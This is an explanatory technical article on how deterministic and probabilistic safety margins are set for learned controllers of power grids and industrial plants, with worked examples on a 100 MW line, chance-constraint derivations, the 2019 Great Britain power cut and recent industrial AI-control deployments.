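# Deterministic and probabilistic safety margins for learned controllers of power systems and other physical infrastructure

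## Learned controllers, uncertain response and safety margins

A safety margin is the distance a controller keeps between the predicted value of a physical quantity and its limit. Power networks, water systems and industrial plants all run with safety margins because nobody can predict exactly how a large physical system will respond to a command. Engineers have traditionally used deterministic margins, which they fix in advance as a round number or an allowance for a listed worst case, without attaching a probability. They calculate a probabilistic margin from the distribution of prediction errors and how often the operator will accept the limit being crossed.

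Deterministic and probabilistic margins both predate machine learning, but they raise new difficulties for a learned controller, whose decision rule or model of the system comes from data or simulated experience. An engineer can often use the physics behind a hand-written equation to bound its error. With a fitted function, the engineer may have only its performance on past data to go by, and data from near a limit are scarce because operators try to avoid operating there.

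### The control loop and its limits

A controller repeatedly measures the system's current state, predicts the effects of the actions available to it, and sends a command to equipment. This cycle may repeat every few seconds when the controller is regulating frequency, or every several minutes when it is scheduling power stations. Some controllers have no separate prediction step because the prediction is implicit in the rule that turns measurements into commands.

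The safety limits are the physical bounds that must hold throughout. In a power network they mostly concern line flow, voltage and frequency. Current heats a line and makes it sag towards the ground, so each line has a thermal rating, which operators often express as a maximum flow in megawatts (MW). Voltage must stay within a band around its nominal value, or motors and electronics malfunction. Frequency, nominally 50 or 60 hertz depending on the country, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. If it strays too far, protective relays disconnect customers or generators. Some limits can be exceeded for longer than others. A line takes minutes to heat up, so a short overload may do no harm, whereas a frequency excursion can trip equipment within seconds.

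A controller cannot set a line flow directly. It can change how much power enters or leaves the network at certain nodes, which engineers call buses, and the flows follow from physics. If one neglects losses, as Ergür, Lindberg and Miller (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis*, do, the active power P_k that enters the network at bus k satisfies

P_k = Σ_m b_km |V_k| |V_m| sin(θ_k − θ_m),

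where |V_k| is the size of the voltage at bus k, θ_k is its phase angle, and b_km is an electrical property of the line between buses k and m. Each term of the sum is the flow on one line. Every bus appears in the equations of its neighbours, so a change of injection at one place moves the flows on many lines, and because of the sine the effect depends on how heavily those lines are already loaded. A controller that treats the effect as a constant will be slightly wrong almost everywhere.

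### Three kinds of learned controller

A controller's policy is a function that takes in measurements and forecasts and returns an action. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm finds the policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome (high for cheap operation, low for an overloaded line), and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the score over many simulated runs. Researchers have applied the method to voltage regulation, frequency control, energy storage and demand response (shifting when electricity is consumed). Ergür and colleagues attribute the difficulty of deploying it in practice to safety constraints, the large amount of experience that training requires, and the need for robust performance in rare but critical contingencies. This last need is directly relevant to safety margins, because a policy learns little about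 events that the simulator rarely produces.

Other learned controllers are trained to imitate an optimiser. Grid operators routinely solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and respect every limit. A full solution takes time, so developers solve the problem offline for many past or simulated situations and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network then returns an approximate solution almost at once. However, the cheapest solution usually loads a congested line to the maximum the problem allows. A neural network whose errors are equally likely to be too high or too low will therefore overload that line about half the time, unless the limits in the training problems already included a margin.

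Another approach keeps the optimiser and learns only the model inside it. The learned model supplies the predictions, and the optimiser treats the limits as explicit constraints at run time. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes a large example from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which plans refinery production with models that combine engineering equations and plant data. The system does not operate valves. The companies put its prediction accuracy at up to 98.5% in key refinery units, but this figure is of limited use for setting a margin because it gives neither the typical error in physical units nor the size of the rare large errors. Errors during operation can also be worse than errors on a test set, because the optimiser picks the action with the best predicted outcome, which tends to be one whose outcome the model predicts too favourably.

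### The margin on a 100 MW line

For example, a transmission line with a thermal rating of 100 MW might carry the output of 25 wind farms. In each interval the controller receives a forecast of the flow. The forecast error (actual flow minus predicted flow) has mean 0. Each farm contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8 MW, and the variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the total error is √(25 × 0.8²) = 4 MW. It would be larger if the farms' errors were positively correlated.

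A battery stands near the wind farms, and it can relieve the line by charging. Write F̂ for the flow that the controller predicts after its own action, and m for the safety margin. The controller must then choose an action such that

F̂ ≤ 100 − m.

With a margin of m = 10 MW below the 100 MW limit, the controller accepts predicted flows of up to 90 MW. If the forecast without any action is 102 MW, it must command enough charging to lower the prediction by at least 12 MW. The actual flow then exceeds the limit only if it is higher than predicted by more than the gap between the prediction and the limit, which is 10 MW when the prediction is 90 MW.

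The margin multiplier k is the margin divided by the standard deviation, here 10/4 = 2.5. The probability of an error that large depends on the shape of the error distribution, which the mean and standard deviation do not determine. A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability, and it gives a value of k once someone has chosen a distribution or a set of possible distributions.

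A fixed rule that keeps ten percent of every line free could produce the same 10 MW margin. The two margins would be indistinguishable on the line, but they differ in what engineers can claim about them and in how they change with conditions. If a better forecast had a standard deviation of 2 MW, the probabilistic margin would shrink to 5 MW at the same k, while the fixed margin would stay at 10 MW. In any windy hour when the line could have carried its full rating, a 10 MW margin means that 10 MWh is either stored in the battery or not generated.

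### Where the errors come from

The 4 MW in the example covers only forecast error, which comes from the weather and customer behaviour and is present whether or not the controller acts.

The controller's estimate of what its own action will do may also be wrong. Suppose it estimates the battery's effect at 0.8, meaning that each megawatt of charging takes 0.8 MW off the line and the rest of the change goes to neighbouring lines. To obtain 12 MW of relief, it commands 15 MW of charging. If the true effect is 0.6, the relief is only 9 MW, and the expected flow is 93 MW instead of the predicted 90 MW. The margin shrinks from 10 MW to 7 MW, or from 2.5 standard deviations of forecast error to 1.75. This error grows with the size of the action, so a 30 MW battery command would leave a shortfall of 6 MW. A margin computed from forecast errors in quiet periods will therefore be too small in the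 hours when the controller intervenes most.

Measurements can be wrong or absent. A meter that reads 3 MW low shifts every prediction based on it. In local distribution networks, the more common problem is that there is no meter, so a controller has to act on estimates. NS Energy, a trade publication, reports that German distribution operators often know very little about the state of individual lines. It quotes Manuela Linke, who led a research project on AI in grids at the Konstanz university of applied sciences, on the lack of valid operating data from the substations that feed local streets.

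Equipment may behave differently from its model. A battery may stop charging early because it is nearly full, or a transformer's setting may differ from the one in the database. Customers' equipment matters as much as the operator's. German suppliers still assign residential customers a standard load profile, a single daily curve of consumption, although a household with solar panels and a battery does not follow that curve. Jann Binder of the solar and hydrogen research centre ZSW told NS Energy that the model "produces serious errors".

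The uncertain response is the part of the system's reaction to a control action that the controller's model does not predict. In the example, it consists of the model's error in predicting the battery's effect and any malfunction of the battery itself. Forecast error is separate, although the line's temperature depends only on the total flow.

The design of a margin depends a good deal on whether an error is redrawn in each interval or stays the same. Wind forecast errors are mostly redrawn: a forecast that is too high now may be too low an hour later. The battery's true effect is fixed, but the designers do not know it. The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Although a model can represent both as probability distributions with the same mean and spread, redrawn errors scatter violations over the year. A wrong value for the battery's effect puts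 the flow 3 MW too high every time the controller commands 15 MW of charging, so violations cluster in the windy hours, and a long average that includes calm days may hide them.

More data can reduce the uncertainty about the battery's effect, but not the forecast error. Suppose the operator records the relief in 16 intervals in which the battery charged at 15 MW, and that forecast errors are independent from one interval to the next. The average of 16 such errors has a standard deviation of 4/√16 = 1 MW, so the operator can detect a systematic shortfall of 3 MW and correct the model. Only a better forecast would reduce the 4 MW of forecast error. In practice the two are harder to separate, because the battery's effect changes whenever the operator switches a neighbouring line and then has to be learned again.

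### Learned controllers in operation in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning now directly controls some industrial plants, though nearly all public information about this use comes from the firms that sell it. The best-known case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that built the system, announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling the unit that removes acid gases with an amine solution (Yokogawa, 2025). The company built a simulator of the plant and used it to train and evaluate the agents. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Yokogawa reports savings of 10% to 15% of amine and steam and around 5% of electric power.

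Yokogawa calls these figures initial results and says a detailed evaluation was under way. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement gives no measurements of his own. The announcement doesn't report how often a pressure, temperature or concentration approached or crossed its limit, so it provides evidence about efficiency but very little about safety margins. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press article that closely follows the vendor's account, adds that the plant's interlocks, which shut equipment down at fixed limits, stayed fully intact. It also credits the agents with adapting to scenarios outside their training, which the vendor's own definition claims only "to a certain extent".

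The same algorithm had an earlier trial at a Japanese chemical plant. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that it ran two valves of a distillation column in Yokkaichi for 35 days in early 2022, and that the plant officially adopted it in March 2023, with 40% less steam than under manual operation. According to the article, the operators kept their interlocks and could switch the AI off at any time. These details call for some caution, because AI agents write the French site's articles and no human reads them before publication. In a June release, Yokogawa (2025) also reports official adoption at a chemical plant.

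In November 2026 the company turned this from a custom project into a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM plant control system that includes AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA reports that the company has deployed over 30,000 CENTUM systems in more than 100 countries since 1975. That figure indicates how many plants might one day use the function, but no published figure shows how many already do. Aramco has also gone beyond Fadhili. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), which is promotional in tone, describes an application that optimises the dose of a crude-processing chemical in real time, and agents that act autonomously within guardrails, including a human in the loop.

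Grid operators are more cautious. PJM runs the transmission grid in a large part of the eastern United States. At a meeting it held on AI in October 2026, its chief strategy officer said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists forecasting, outage planning and operator training among the intended uses, and insists on operator discretion. One tool already in use at PJM checks the paperwork of new power plants that apply for a connection.

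Public research money in the United States goes to similar tools. The Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects in July 2026, several of them for grid operation. POWER magazine notes that nearly all are first-phase awards, meant to test whether an approach works at all. The project closest to the control room, led by Siemens Energy, is to generate options for switching grid components to relieve congestion and rank them by risk and technical constraints. A human operator will review each recommendation before any switching takes place. Vendors of plant software describe their products similarly. Emerson (2026) presents five AI agents for power and water plants that monitor equipment and recommend actions while operators "always retain command".

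Academic work on direct control is further along than practice. *Learning to control in power systems*, a paper in *Electric Power Systems Research*, examines four safety problems of learning-based control through case studies in frequency regulation and distribution networks, and offers design guidelines. In Germany, the municipal utility Stadtwerk am See worked with several research institutes on prototypes of AI-based controllers for low-voltage networks, using data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen. Jan Etzel, who heads the utility's grid operation, told NS Energy that the project had successfully simulated grid control. The utility had previously tried conventional algorithms for this, and he said it could use the new ones only because it had first installed measuring equipment widely in the low-voltage grid.

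## Deterministic margins: fixed bands, listed contingencies and worst cases

A deterministic margin guarantees that a system stays within a limit as long as a stated condition is met. The condition may be that the total error does not exceed a maximum, that any equipment failure is on a given list, or that the errors belong to a set for which engineers can calculate the worst case.

### Fixed bands and listed contingencies

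The simplest rule for the 100 MW line is a fixed band of 10 MW, which caps the planned flow at 90 MW. This guarantees that the line won't be overloaded as long as errors in the wind forecast and the battery's effect together add no more than 10 MW to the predicted flow. The band is the same on a calm night as in a storm, and it gives no estimate of how often the line will be overloaded.

The N-1 criterion sets the margin with a list of failures instead of a round number. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) defines a power system as secure under this criterion if it stays within its limits in normal operation and during the outage of any single component. Its optimisation problem therefore includes the flow on every line, both with everything in service and after the loss of each line or generator.

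Suppose a neighbouring line carries 30 MW, and 40% of this would shift to the 100 MW line if the neighbouring line tripped. The controller then has to keep 12 MW free on the 100 MW line, so it can plan a flow of at most 88 MW. If the neighbouring line carries 50 MW, 20 MW would shift and the maximum planned flow falls to 80 MW. An N-1 margin therefore changes with the state of the network, unlike a fixed band.

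The margin covers only the outage. If wind pushes the actual flow from 88 MW to 93 MW, the line is still within its rating, but a nearby outage would load it to 105 MW. Roald and colleagues reported that operational planning usually ignored forecast uncertainty, and that growing uncertainty was causing frequent N-1 violations of this kind in real time.

The loss of a power station lowers the frequency of the whole system. Operators therefore hold reserves of generators, batteries and other resources that can quickly make up a shortfall. Under N-1, they size these reserves to the largest amount of power that a single failure could remove, and some reserve rules add a probabilistic amount for forecast errors. This guarantees that frequency stays within its band after a single listed failure, as long as everything else stays connected and the reserves deliver the power they are committed to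 supply.

### The worst case over a set of errors

An uncertainty set contains all the errors against which a method guarantees safety. For the wind farms, let e_i be the error of farm i in megawatts, and suppose that no farm can err by more than 2.4 MW, which is three times its standard deviation of 0.8 MW. The flow is highest when all 25 farms exceed their forecasts by the full amount:

25 × 2.4 MW = 60 MW.

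With a margin of 60 MW, the controller may plan at most 40 MW. Forecast errors then cannot overload the line, whether the farms err together or separately, as long as each farm's error stays within its own bound.

A less cautious engineer might assume that at most five farms err fully at once. The usual way to write this is to keep the bound on each farm and add a budget for the total:

|e_i| ≤ 2.4 for every i, and |e_1| + |e_2| + … + |e_25| ≤ 5 × 2.4 = 12.

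The margin falls to 12 MW, so the controller may plan 88 MW. The set also includes cases in which the forecasts for all 25 farms are off by up to 0.48 MW each. If six farms exceed their forecasts by 2.4 MW each and the other forecasts are exact, the total error is 14.4 MW, and a line planned at 88 MW carries 102.4 MW.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Another common choice is a ball, which limits the square root of the sum of squared errors. A ball with a radius of 2.4 MW gives the same 12 MW margin on this line, because its worst case is an error of 0.48 MW at all 25 farms. But on a line that carries the output of only five farms, the budget still requires 12 MW, whereas the ball requires 2.4 × √5 ≈ 5.4 MW because it excludes the case in which all five err fully at once.

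The set can also include uncertainty about the battery's effect. Suppose the engineers know only that each megawatt of charging relieves the line by between 0.6 and 0.8 MW, and the controller's model uses 0.8. The relief from u megawatts of charging may then be up to 0.2u less than the model predicts, so the margin becomes 12 + 0.2u. If the forecast flow without any action is 102 MW, the controller has to command about 23.3 MW of charging, compared with 17.5 MW if the relief were known to be 0.8 MW per megawatt.

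Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method*, use a bound of this kind for solar inverters that keep the voltage of a local network below its upper limit. Their controller uses an estimated matrix of each inverter's effect on each voltage. It measures the voltages after every step and corrects the inverters, with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. They add a safety factor to the penalty's weight and compute this factor from an upper bound on the distance between the estimated matrix and the true one.

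The simulated test network had 56 buses, a nominal voltage of 12 kV and a band of ±5%, so the upper limit was 12.6 kV. Without control, the highest voltage was 12.77 kV. With a matrix that was wrong by 52.8%, the controller settled at 12.59 kV. An optimiser that treated the same matrix as exact and used no feedback kept the voltage to 12.39 kV by curtailing more solar power than necessary. The safety factor made up most of the penalty weight.

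The guarantee covers only the voltage at which the controller settles, although violations before then were small in the simulations. It also requires a valid bound on the model error. Zhang and Zhang could calculate this bound because they had derived the incorrect matrices from the correct one, but a utility with poor records of its network would not have the correct matrix. The simulations used linearised power flow, so they do not test the error that linearisation introduces.

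### Errors that accumulate over several steps

A controller that plans several hours ahead has to allow for errors that add up from one interval to the next. Robust control does this by carrying the error bound forward at each step.

For example, suppose the energy that the battery beside the line takes in each hour can differ from the plan by up to 2 MWh. After six hours, the stored energy could be as much as 12 MWh above the plan. A controller that never revises its plan would have to keep 12 MWh of capacity free to be sure the battery never overfills.

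Now suppose the controller measures the stored energy every hour and corrects half of any deviation during the next hour. Let d_t be the deviation at hour t, a the share of it that remains after the correction, and w_t the new error, which is never larger than w. Then

d_{t+1} = a·d_t + w_t, and after n steps |d_n| ≤ w(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)) = w(1 − a^n)/(1 − a).

With a = 0.5 and w = 2 MWh, the bound is 2 MWh after one hour, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, and it always stays below 4. The controller plans with a capacity reduced by these amounts, and the true stored energy stays inside a band around the plan, which control engineers call a tube. Up to 2 MW of the battery's power has to stay free for the corrections. Because a correction that reduces charging puts power back on the line, the line also needs up to 1.6 MW more margin.

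The guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including one in which every error has the same sign, as long as no single error exceeds w. With a learned model, w has to cover the difference between prediction and reality in every state the controller might reach, but test data give only the largest difference observed so far. The calculation also requires a known correction rule, which a neural network does not readily provide. Designers can avoid this second problem by having the learned component make the plan and a simple linear rule make the corrections.

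### How large a set a controller can absorb

All these methods start from a set of errors and compute a margin. *Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (Kazi and Sundar, 2026) instead takes a network, its operating point and its controller as given, and finds how far a set of disturbances can be scaled up before a limit is violated. The largest possible scaling is the flexibility margin.

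Their disturbances are increases in load. The vector η holds the fractional increase at each bus, and the set contains all non-negative η whose Euclidean length is at most ρ. The controller responds by fixed linear rules. Generators and batteries inside the network cover set shares of any extra demand, the upstream grid covers the rest, and voltage-support devices adjust their reactive power in proportion to the local voltage error. With a linear network model, each quantity y_i that has a limit then depends on the disturbance in a simple way:

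y_i(η) = ȳ_i + ψ_i·η,

where ȳ_i is its value without disturbance and the vector ψ_i contains its sensitivity to each load. The worst increase over the whole set is ρ times the length of the positive part of ψ_i. Each upper limit therefore becomes one inequality, with a similar one for each lower limit:

ȳ_i + ρ‖[ψ_i]₊‖ ≤ y_i^max.

Only ρ is unknown, so the problem is a linear program in one variable. Its solution is the smallest ratio of headroom to sensitivity among all the limits.

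The same calculation applies to the 100 MW line, with wind errors in megawatts in place of load increases. At a planned flow of 88 MW, the headroom is 12 MW. A 1 MW error at any of the 25 farms changes the line flow by 1 MW, so the sensitivity vector is 25 ones and has length 5. The margin is therefore 12/5 = 2.4 MW, the radius of the ball in the earlier example. If the controller made the battery cancel half of every deviation, and the battery had enough power to do so, the sensitivity would halve and the margin would double to 4.8 MW with no change to the line or its rating.

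Kazi and Sundar applied the method to a feeder of the Iowa-240 test system with 162 buses, 135 loads and three controllable generators. They measured the margin as how much all loads could grow equally before reaching the edge of the set. With generator capacity 20% above the baseline, the loads could grow by 1.14 times their nominal value when the voltage devices reacted gently (a gain of 0.3), but by only 0.63 times when they reacted more strongly (a gain of 0.5). Raising the extra capacity to 100% added only about 0.1 at either gain, so controller tuning affected the margin far more than generator capacity did. When the researchers limited which load measurements each generator could receive, about 40% of the communication links were enough to recover more than 99% of the full margin.

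The network model, LinDistFlow, neglects losses, treats voltage drops as linear in the flows and has no time steps. Kazi and Sundar therefore checked the result against the non-linear equations, using 212 disturbances in different directions. At half and three quarters of the certified size, all 212 stayed within the limits. At the certified size, 12 exceeded them, and the worst used 108% of the headroom. The calculation is exact for the linear model but slightly overestimates the safe set for the non-linear one, so a careful user would reduce the certified set by perhaps a tenth.

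When the disturbances were 25% larger than the certified size, 200 of the 212 were still harmless. A worst-case margin depends on the few most damaging directions, so it is much stricter than necessary in the others. The method also requires knowing how the controller will respond to each disturbance. For a fixed linear rule, this follows from the equations, but for a neural network, engineers would first have to find a reliable bound on its response.

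### The case for and against

Deterministic margins are easy to audit. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a regulator can establish whether an operator held the required reserve. They also require no error distribution, which helps with a new plant that has a short record or a failure that has never happened. They suit opaque policies because the checks don't depend on why the policy chose an action. Checking a fixed band only takes a comparison between the predicted flow and 90 MW, and an engineer can test the N-1 criterion by simulating each outage after the policy's proposed action.

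The most obvious objection is cost. In a windy hour when the line could be full, the 60 MW margin keeps 48 MWh more off the line than the 12 MW margin. Roald and colleagues describe worst-case methods as often very conservative and therefore expensive. Zhang and Zhang similarly object that the robust component of an earlier voltage controller could cause large solar curtailment. A fixed band also wastes capacity in calm weather and may be too narrow in a storm. Engineers can let the set vary with the forecast, but they then need data on how errors vary, and the method loses much of its simplicity.

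The most important safety objection is to how the set is chosen. Nothing physical prevents a sixth wind farm from reaching its error bound when five already have. The only reason to stop at five is that six seems unlikely, which depends on whether the farms lie under the same weather front. The engineer who picks the number has judged that likelihood without writing it down, so nobody can later compare it with the record. The 60 MW margin avoids judging how many farms err together, but the 2.4 MW bound on each farm still depends on a judgment of likelihood. A defender of deterministic margins can fairly reply that a very small stated probability, computed from a few years of data, also rests on judgment. However, data can at least contradict a stated probability.

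### The Great Britain power cut of 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid lost more generation than its operator had secured against, and more than a million customers lost power. No learned controller was involved, but the event is a well-documented test of a margin sized to the largest single loss.

The British security standard requires the operator to hold enough reserve for the largest loss of supply that a credible fault could cause. After such a loss, frequency must stay at or above 49.5 Hz or return there within 60 seconds, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). On the afternoon of the outage, the largest single risk was a group of three generators near Saltend, which exported 969 MW. The operator held fast-acting reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW.

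At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The protection equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, as designed. ESO, the system operator, describes the losses that followed in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

| Time | Loss | MW | Total, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small generators, on detecting a jump in the voltage waveform | 150 | 150 |
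| 16:52:33 | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| 16:52:34 | Little Barford power station, steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| 16:52:34 | Small generators, on detecting a rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| 16:53:31 | Little Barford, first gas turbine | 210 | 1,691 |
| 16:53:58 | Little Barford, second gas turbine | 187 | 1,878 |

The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and frequency had begun to recover when the first gas turbine failed. Frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays disconnected customers nine seconds before the second gas turbine failed. Including additional small generators that tripped at 49 Hz, Ofgem puts the loss before the disconnection at 1,990 MW or more, about twice the loss the system was secured against.

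The margin was large enough for the listed event, a loss of 1,000 MW. ESO simulated this loss under that day's conditions, once with the contracted reserve and once with the reserve that providers actually delivered, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz both times. On 1 July, under similar conditions, an undersea cable from Belgium had tripped while importing 1,000 MW, and frequency had also stayed within the limit.

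The guarantee failed because its other conditions did not hold. It depended on large generators staying connected through a routine fault, as the grid's technical code requires. Hornsea 1 was still being commissioned, and the operator had relied heavily on the owner's own certification. The turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance and shut down most of the wind farm. The guarantee was also based on a fixed size of loss, but the falling frequency caused more generators to disconnect.

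Ofgem also found that reserve providers due to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than required, though it did not think full delivery would have prevented the disconnection. For the large generators that must provide this service, ESO reports delivery of 103% of the requirement, whereas Ofgem reports a shortfall of about 25%. Even with a deterministic margin, it can be hard to establish afterwards how much of it was available.

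The effect of the emergency disconnection was also uncertain. The relays cut off 892 MW of demand by Ofgem's count, but demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time, for reasons it could not fully explain. The disconnection was still enough, and frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning strike.

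The standard did not require the operator to cover two large failures at once, which ESO described as extremely rare. But a single credible fault that was on the list could have caused a similar power cut that afternoon, even without the failures at Hornsea and Little Barford. Ofgem examined what would have happened if both circuits of the line serving the Saltend generators had failed. Small generators would have tripped as well, first from the voltage disturbance and then from the rapid fall in frequency. The total loss would have been at least 1,600 MW, again more than the reserve could cover.

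The operator knew that faults could trip small generators. Its policy was to add the losses from voltage disturbances to the secured amount only in periods of higher risk, such as lightning storms, or when it considered this economic. On 9 August it held reserve for 31 MW more than Saltend's output, although more than 2,000 lightning strikes had hit the mainland in the two hours before five o'clock. Ofgem calls the policy an economic and risk-based assessment of potential faults, so the margin depended partly on a judgment of likelihood, though it had no stated probability. Both reports recommended reviewing the security standard.

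## Chance constraints and the margins they imply

A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability. For the flow F on the 100 MW line it reads

P(F ≤ 100) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the violation probability that the operator accepts, here in each interval. Unlike the British operator in 2019, an operator that uses a chance constraint has to state this probability, and the margin follows from it and the distribution of the prediction error.

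The method comes from operations research. Charnes and Cooper proposed it in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) made it practical by showing how, for a general class of linear decision rules, to turn a problem with random data into an optimisation problem with no random elements.

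### Deriving the margin for one limit

Write the actual flow as the prediction plus an error, F = F̂ + e, where e has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The line stays within its rating whenever e ≤ 100 − F̂. Dividing both sides by σ gives a scaled error z = e/σ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance constraint becomes

P(z ≤ (100 − F̂)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Let k be the smallest number for which P(z ≤ k) ≥ 1 − ε. The probability on the left can only rise as the gap between prediction and rating widens, so the constraint holds exactly when (100 − F̂)/σ ≥ k, which means

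F̂ ≤ 100 − kσ.

This inequality is deterministic. The safety margin is m = kσ, where k is the margin multiplier. If the errors are normal and ε is 5%, k is 1.645. With σ = 4 MW, the margin is 6.6 MW, and the controller may plan up to 93.4 MW. If the forecast is biased, so the error has a nonzero mean μ, the margin becomes μ + kσ. Roald and colleagues allow for a nonzero mean because some forecasts give the most likely value instead of the mean, and the two differ when the distribution is skewed. The same calculation applies to a reservoir level or a reactor temperature.

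A controller with a fixed band also checks F̂ ≤ 100 − m, so disputes between the two approaches are often about how to compute m. A 10 MW band leaves some probability of overload, as a chance constraint does. If an engineer objects to chance constraints because a thermal rating should be a hard limit, the objection is to the size of ε or to the data used to estimate σ.

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of margin. Roald and colleagues do this by putting a chance constraint on every line flow after every listed outage. The 88 MW plan in the earlier N-1 example leaves no margin for wind errors, so if the errors are symmetric, the line would be overloaded half the time after an outage. Subtracting the 6.6 MW margin lowers the plan to 81.4 MW and reduces the probability of an overload after the outage to 5%.

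### Margins that depend on the controller's action

Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, applied the method to generator dispatch in large grids. An overloaded line is more likely to trip the longer it stays hot, so they would ideally limit the share of time that each line spends above its rating. Because that would require simulating the grid's behaviour within each dispatch period, they limit the probability of exceeding the rating instead.

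They assume that the forecast errors of different wind farms are normally distributed and independent. Wind at 10 metres per second travels about 9 km in a 15-minute dispatch period, so they expect farms more than 10 km apart to fluctuate independently within that period. This argument is reasonable for gusts, but it does not cover a weather front that arrives earlier than forecast and pushes the errors of all the farms in the same direction.

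When the wind deviates from the forecast, each generator in the model compensates for a fixed share of the total deviation. The flow on any line then deviates from its prediction by a weighted sum of the wind errors, which is normal if the errors are independent and normal. The weights depend on the generators' shares, which the optimiser also chooses, so it can reduce the flow's standard deviation σ as well as the predicted flow.

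On the 100 MW line, a battery that cancels half of every deviation lowers σ from 4 to 2 MW and the 5% margin from 6.6 to 3.3 MW. Each megawatt of charging relieves the line by 0.8 MW, so the battery's corrections have a standard deviation of 2.5 MW. The battery's own power limit then also needs a margin of 7.7 MW if the required correction may exceed that limit in at most 0.1% of intervals.

The uncertain response enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose the engineers describe the relief per megawatt of charging with a normal distribution that has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, independent of the forecast error. If the controller commands u megawatts of charging, the constraint is

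F̂ + k√(4² + (0.1u)²) ≤ 100.

At ε = 5%, the margin grows with the size of the command, from 7.0 MW for a 15 MW command to 8.2 MW for a 30 MW command. However, the 5% is now an average over all the values of the battery's effect that the engineers consider possible, so the actual overload rate depends on the true value. With the full 30 MW command and a predicted flow at the tightened limit, the line is overloaded in 9.6% of intervals if the true effect is 0.7, and in 0.25% if it is 0.9.

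Inequalities with a square root of this kind are second-order cone constraints. Solvers handle small numbers of them well, but a large grid has thousands. On a Polish grid model with 2,746 buses, one commercial solver ran for almost an hour without finding a feasible plan. Bienstock and colleagues replaced the cone constraints with linear approximations, solved the problem, added a linear constraint where the violation was worst, and repeated. For a version of the same grid, this took 25 rounds and about 30 seconds, fast enough for a dispatch every 15 minutes.

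### The multiplier under five assumptions

k depends on what the engineers assume about the shape of the error distribution. Roald and colleagues give formulas for k under five assumptions, and the table applies them to the 100 MW line with σ = 4 MW.

| Assumption about the error | Multiplier k | Margin at ε = 5%, MW | At 1%, MW | At 0.1%, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) | 6.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
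| Student's t, ν = 4 | √((ν − 2)/ν) · t_ν⁻¹(1 − ε) | 6.0 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | √(2/(9ε)) | 8.4 | 18.9 | 59.6 |
| Unimodal | √(4/(9ε) − 1) | 11.2 | 26.4 | 84.2 |
| Only mean and variance known | √((1 − ε)/ε) | 17.4 | 39.8 | 126 |

Here Φ⁻¹ and t_ν⁻¹ are the inverse cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution and Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. A unimodal distribution has a single peak. The formulas for the two unimodal cases hold for ε up to 1/6.

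At ε = 5%, Student's t distribution requires a smaller margin than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, even though its tails are heavier. This is because it also has more of its probability near the centre. With four degrees of freedom, it requires the larger margin only when ε is below about 2.5%. The choice between the two distributions matters most at small ε, where engineers have the fewest observations to base it on.

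The first two rows require engineers to specify a distribution, while the other three require only a property of it, and the margin then covers every distribution with that property. The property engineers can justify depends on the source of the error. Roald and colleagues consider a single peak likely for errors in load, wind and solar forecasts, because actual values cluster around the forecast. For intraday electricity trades, which can follow almost any distribution, they assume only a mean and a variance.

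The formula for that last case has a short proof. For any a > 0, a scaled error of at least k implies (z + a)² ≥ (k + a)². The average of (z + a)² is 1 + a², so

P(z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + a²)/(k + a)².

The right-hand side is smallest at a = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this to ε and solving for k gives the formula. The bound is exact because one distribution attains it. Under that distribution, at ε = 5%, the flow would be 17.4 MW above the forecast in 5% of intervals and 0.9 MW below it in the rest. The output of 25 wind farms won't behave like that. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak excludes this case and reduces the margin from 17.4 to 11.2 MW.

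The three general margins grow roughly as 1/√ε. Reducing ε from 5% to 0.1% makes them about seven times as large, while the normal margin less than doubles. A margin of 126 MW on a 100 MW line means that no plan with power flowing in the intended direction can meet the constraint. Even if the predicted flow is zero, the mean and variance alone guarantee only that the overload probability is at most 1/(1 + 25²), or 0.16%.

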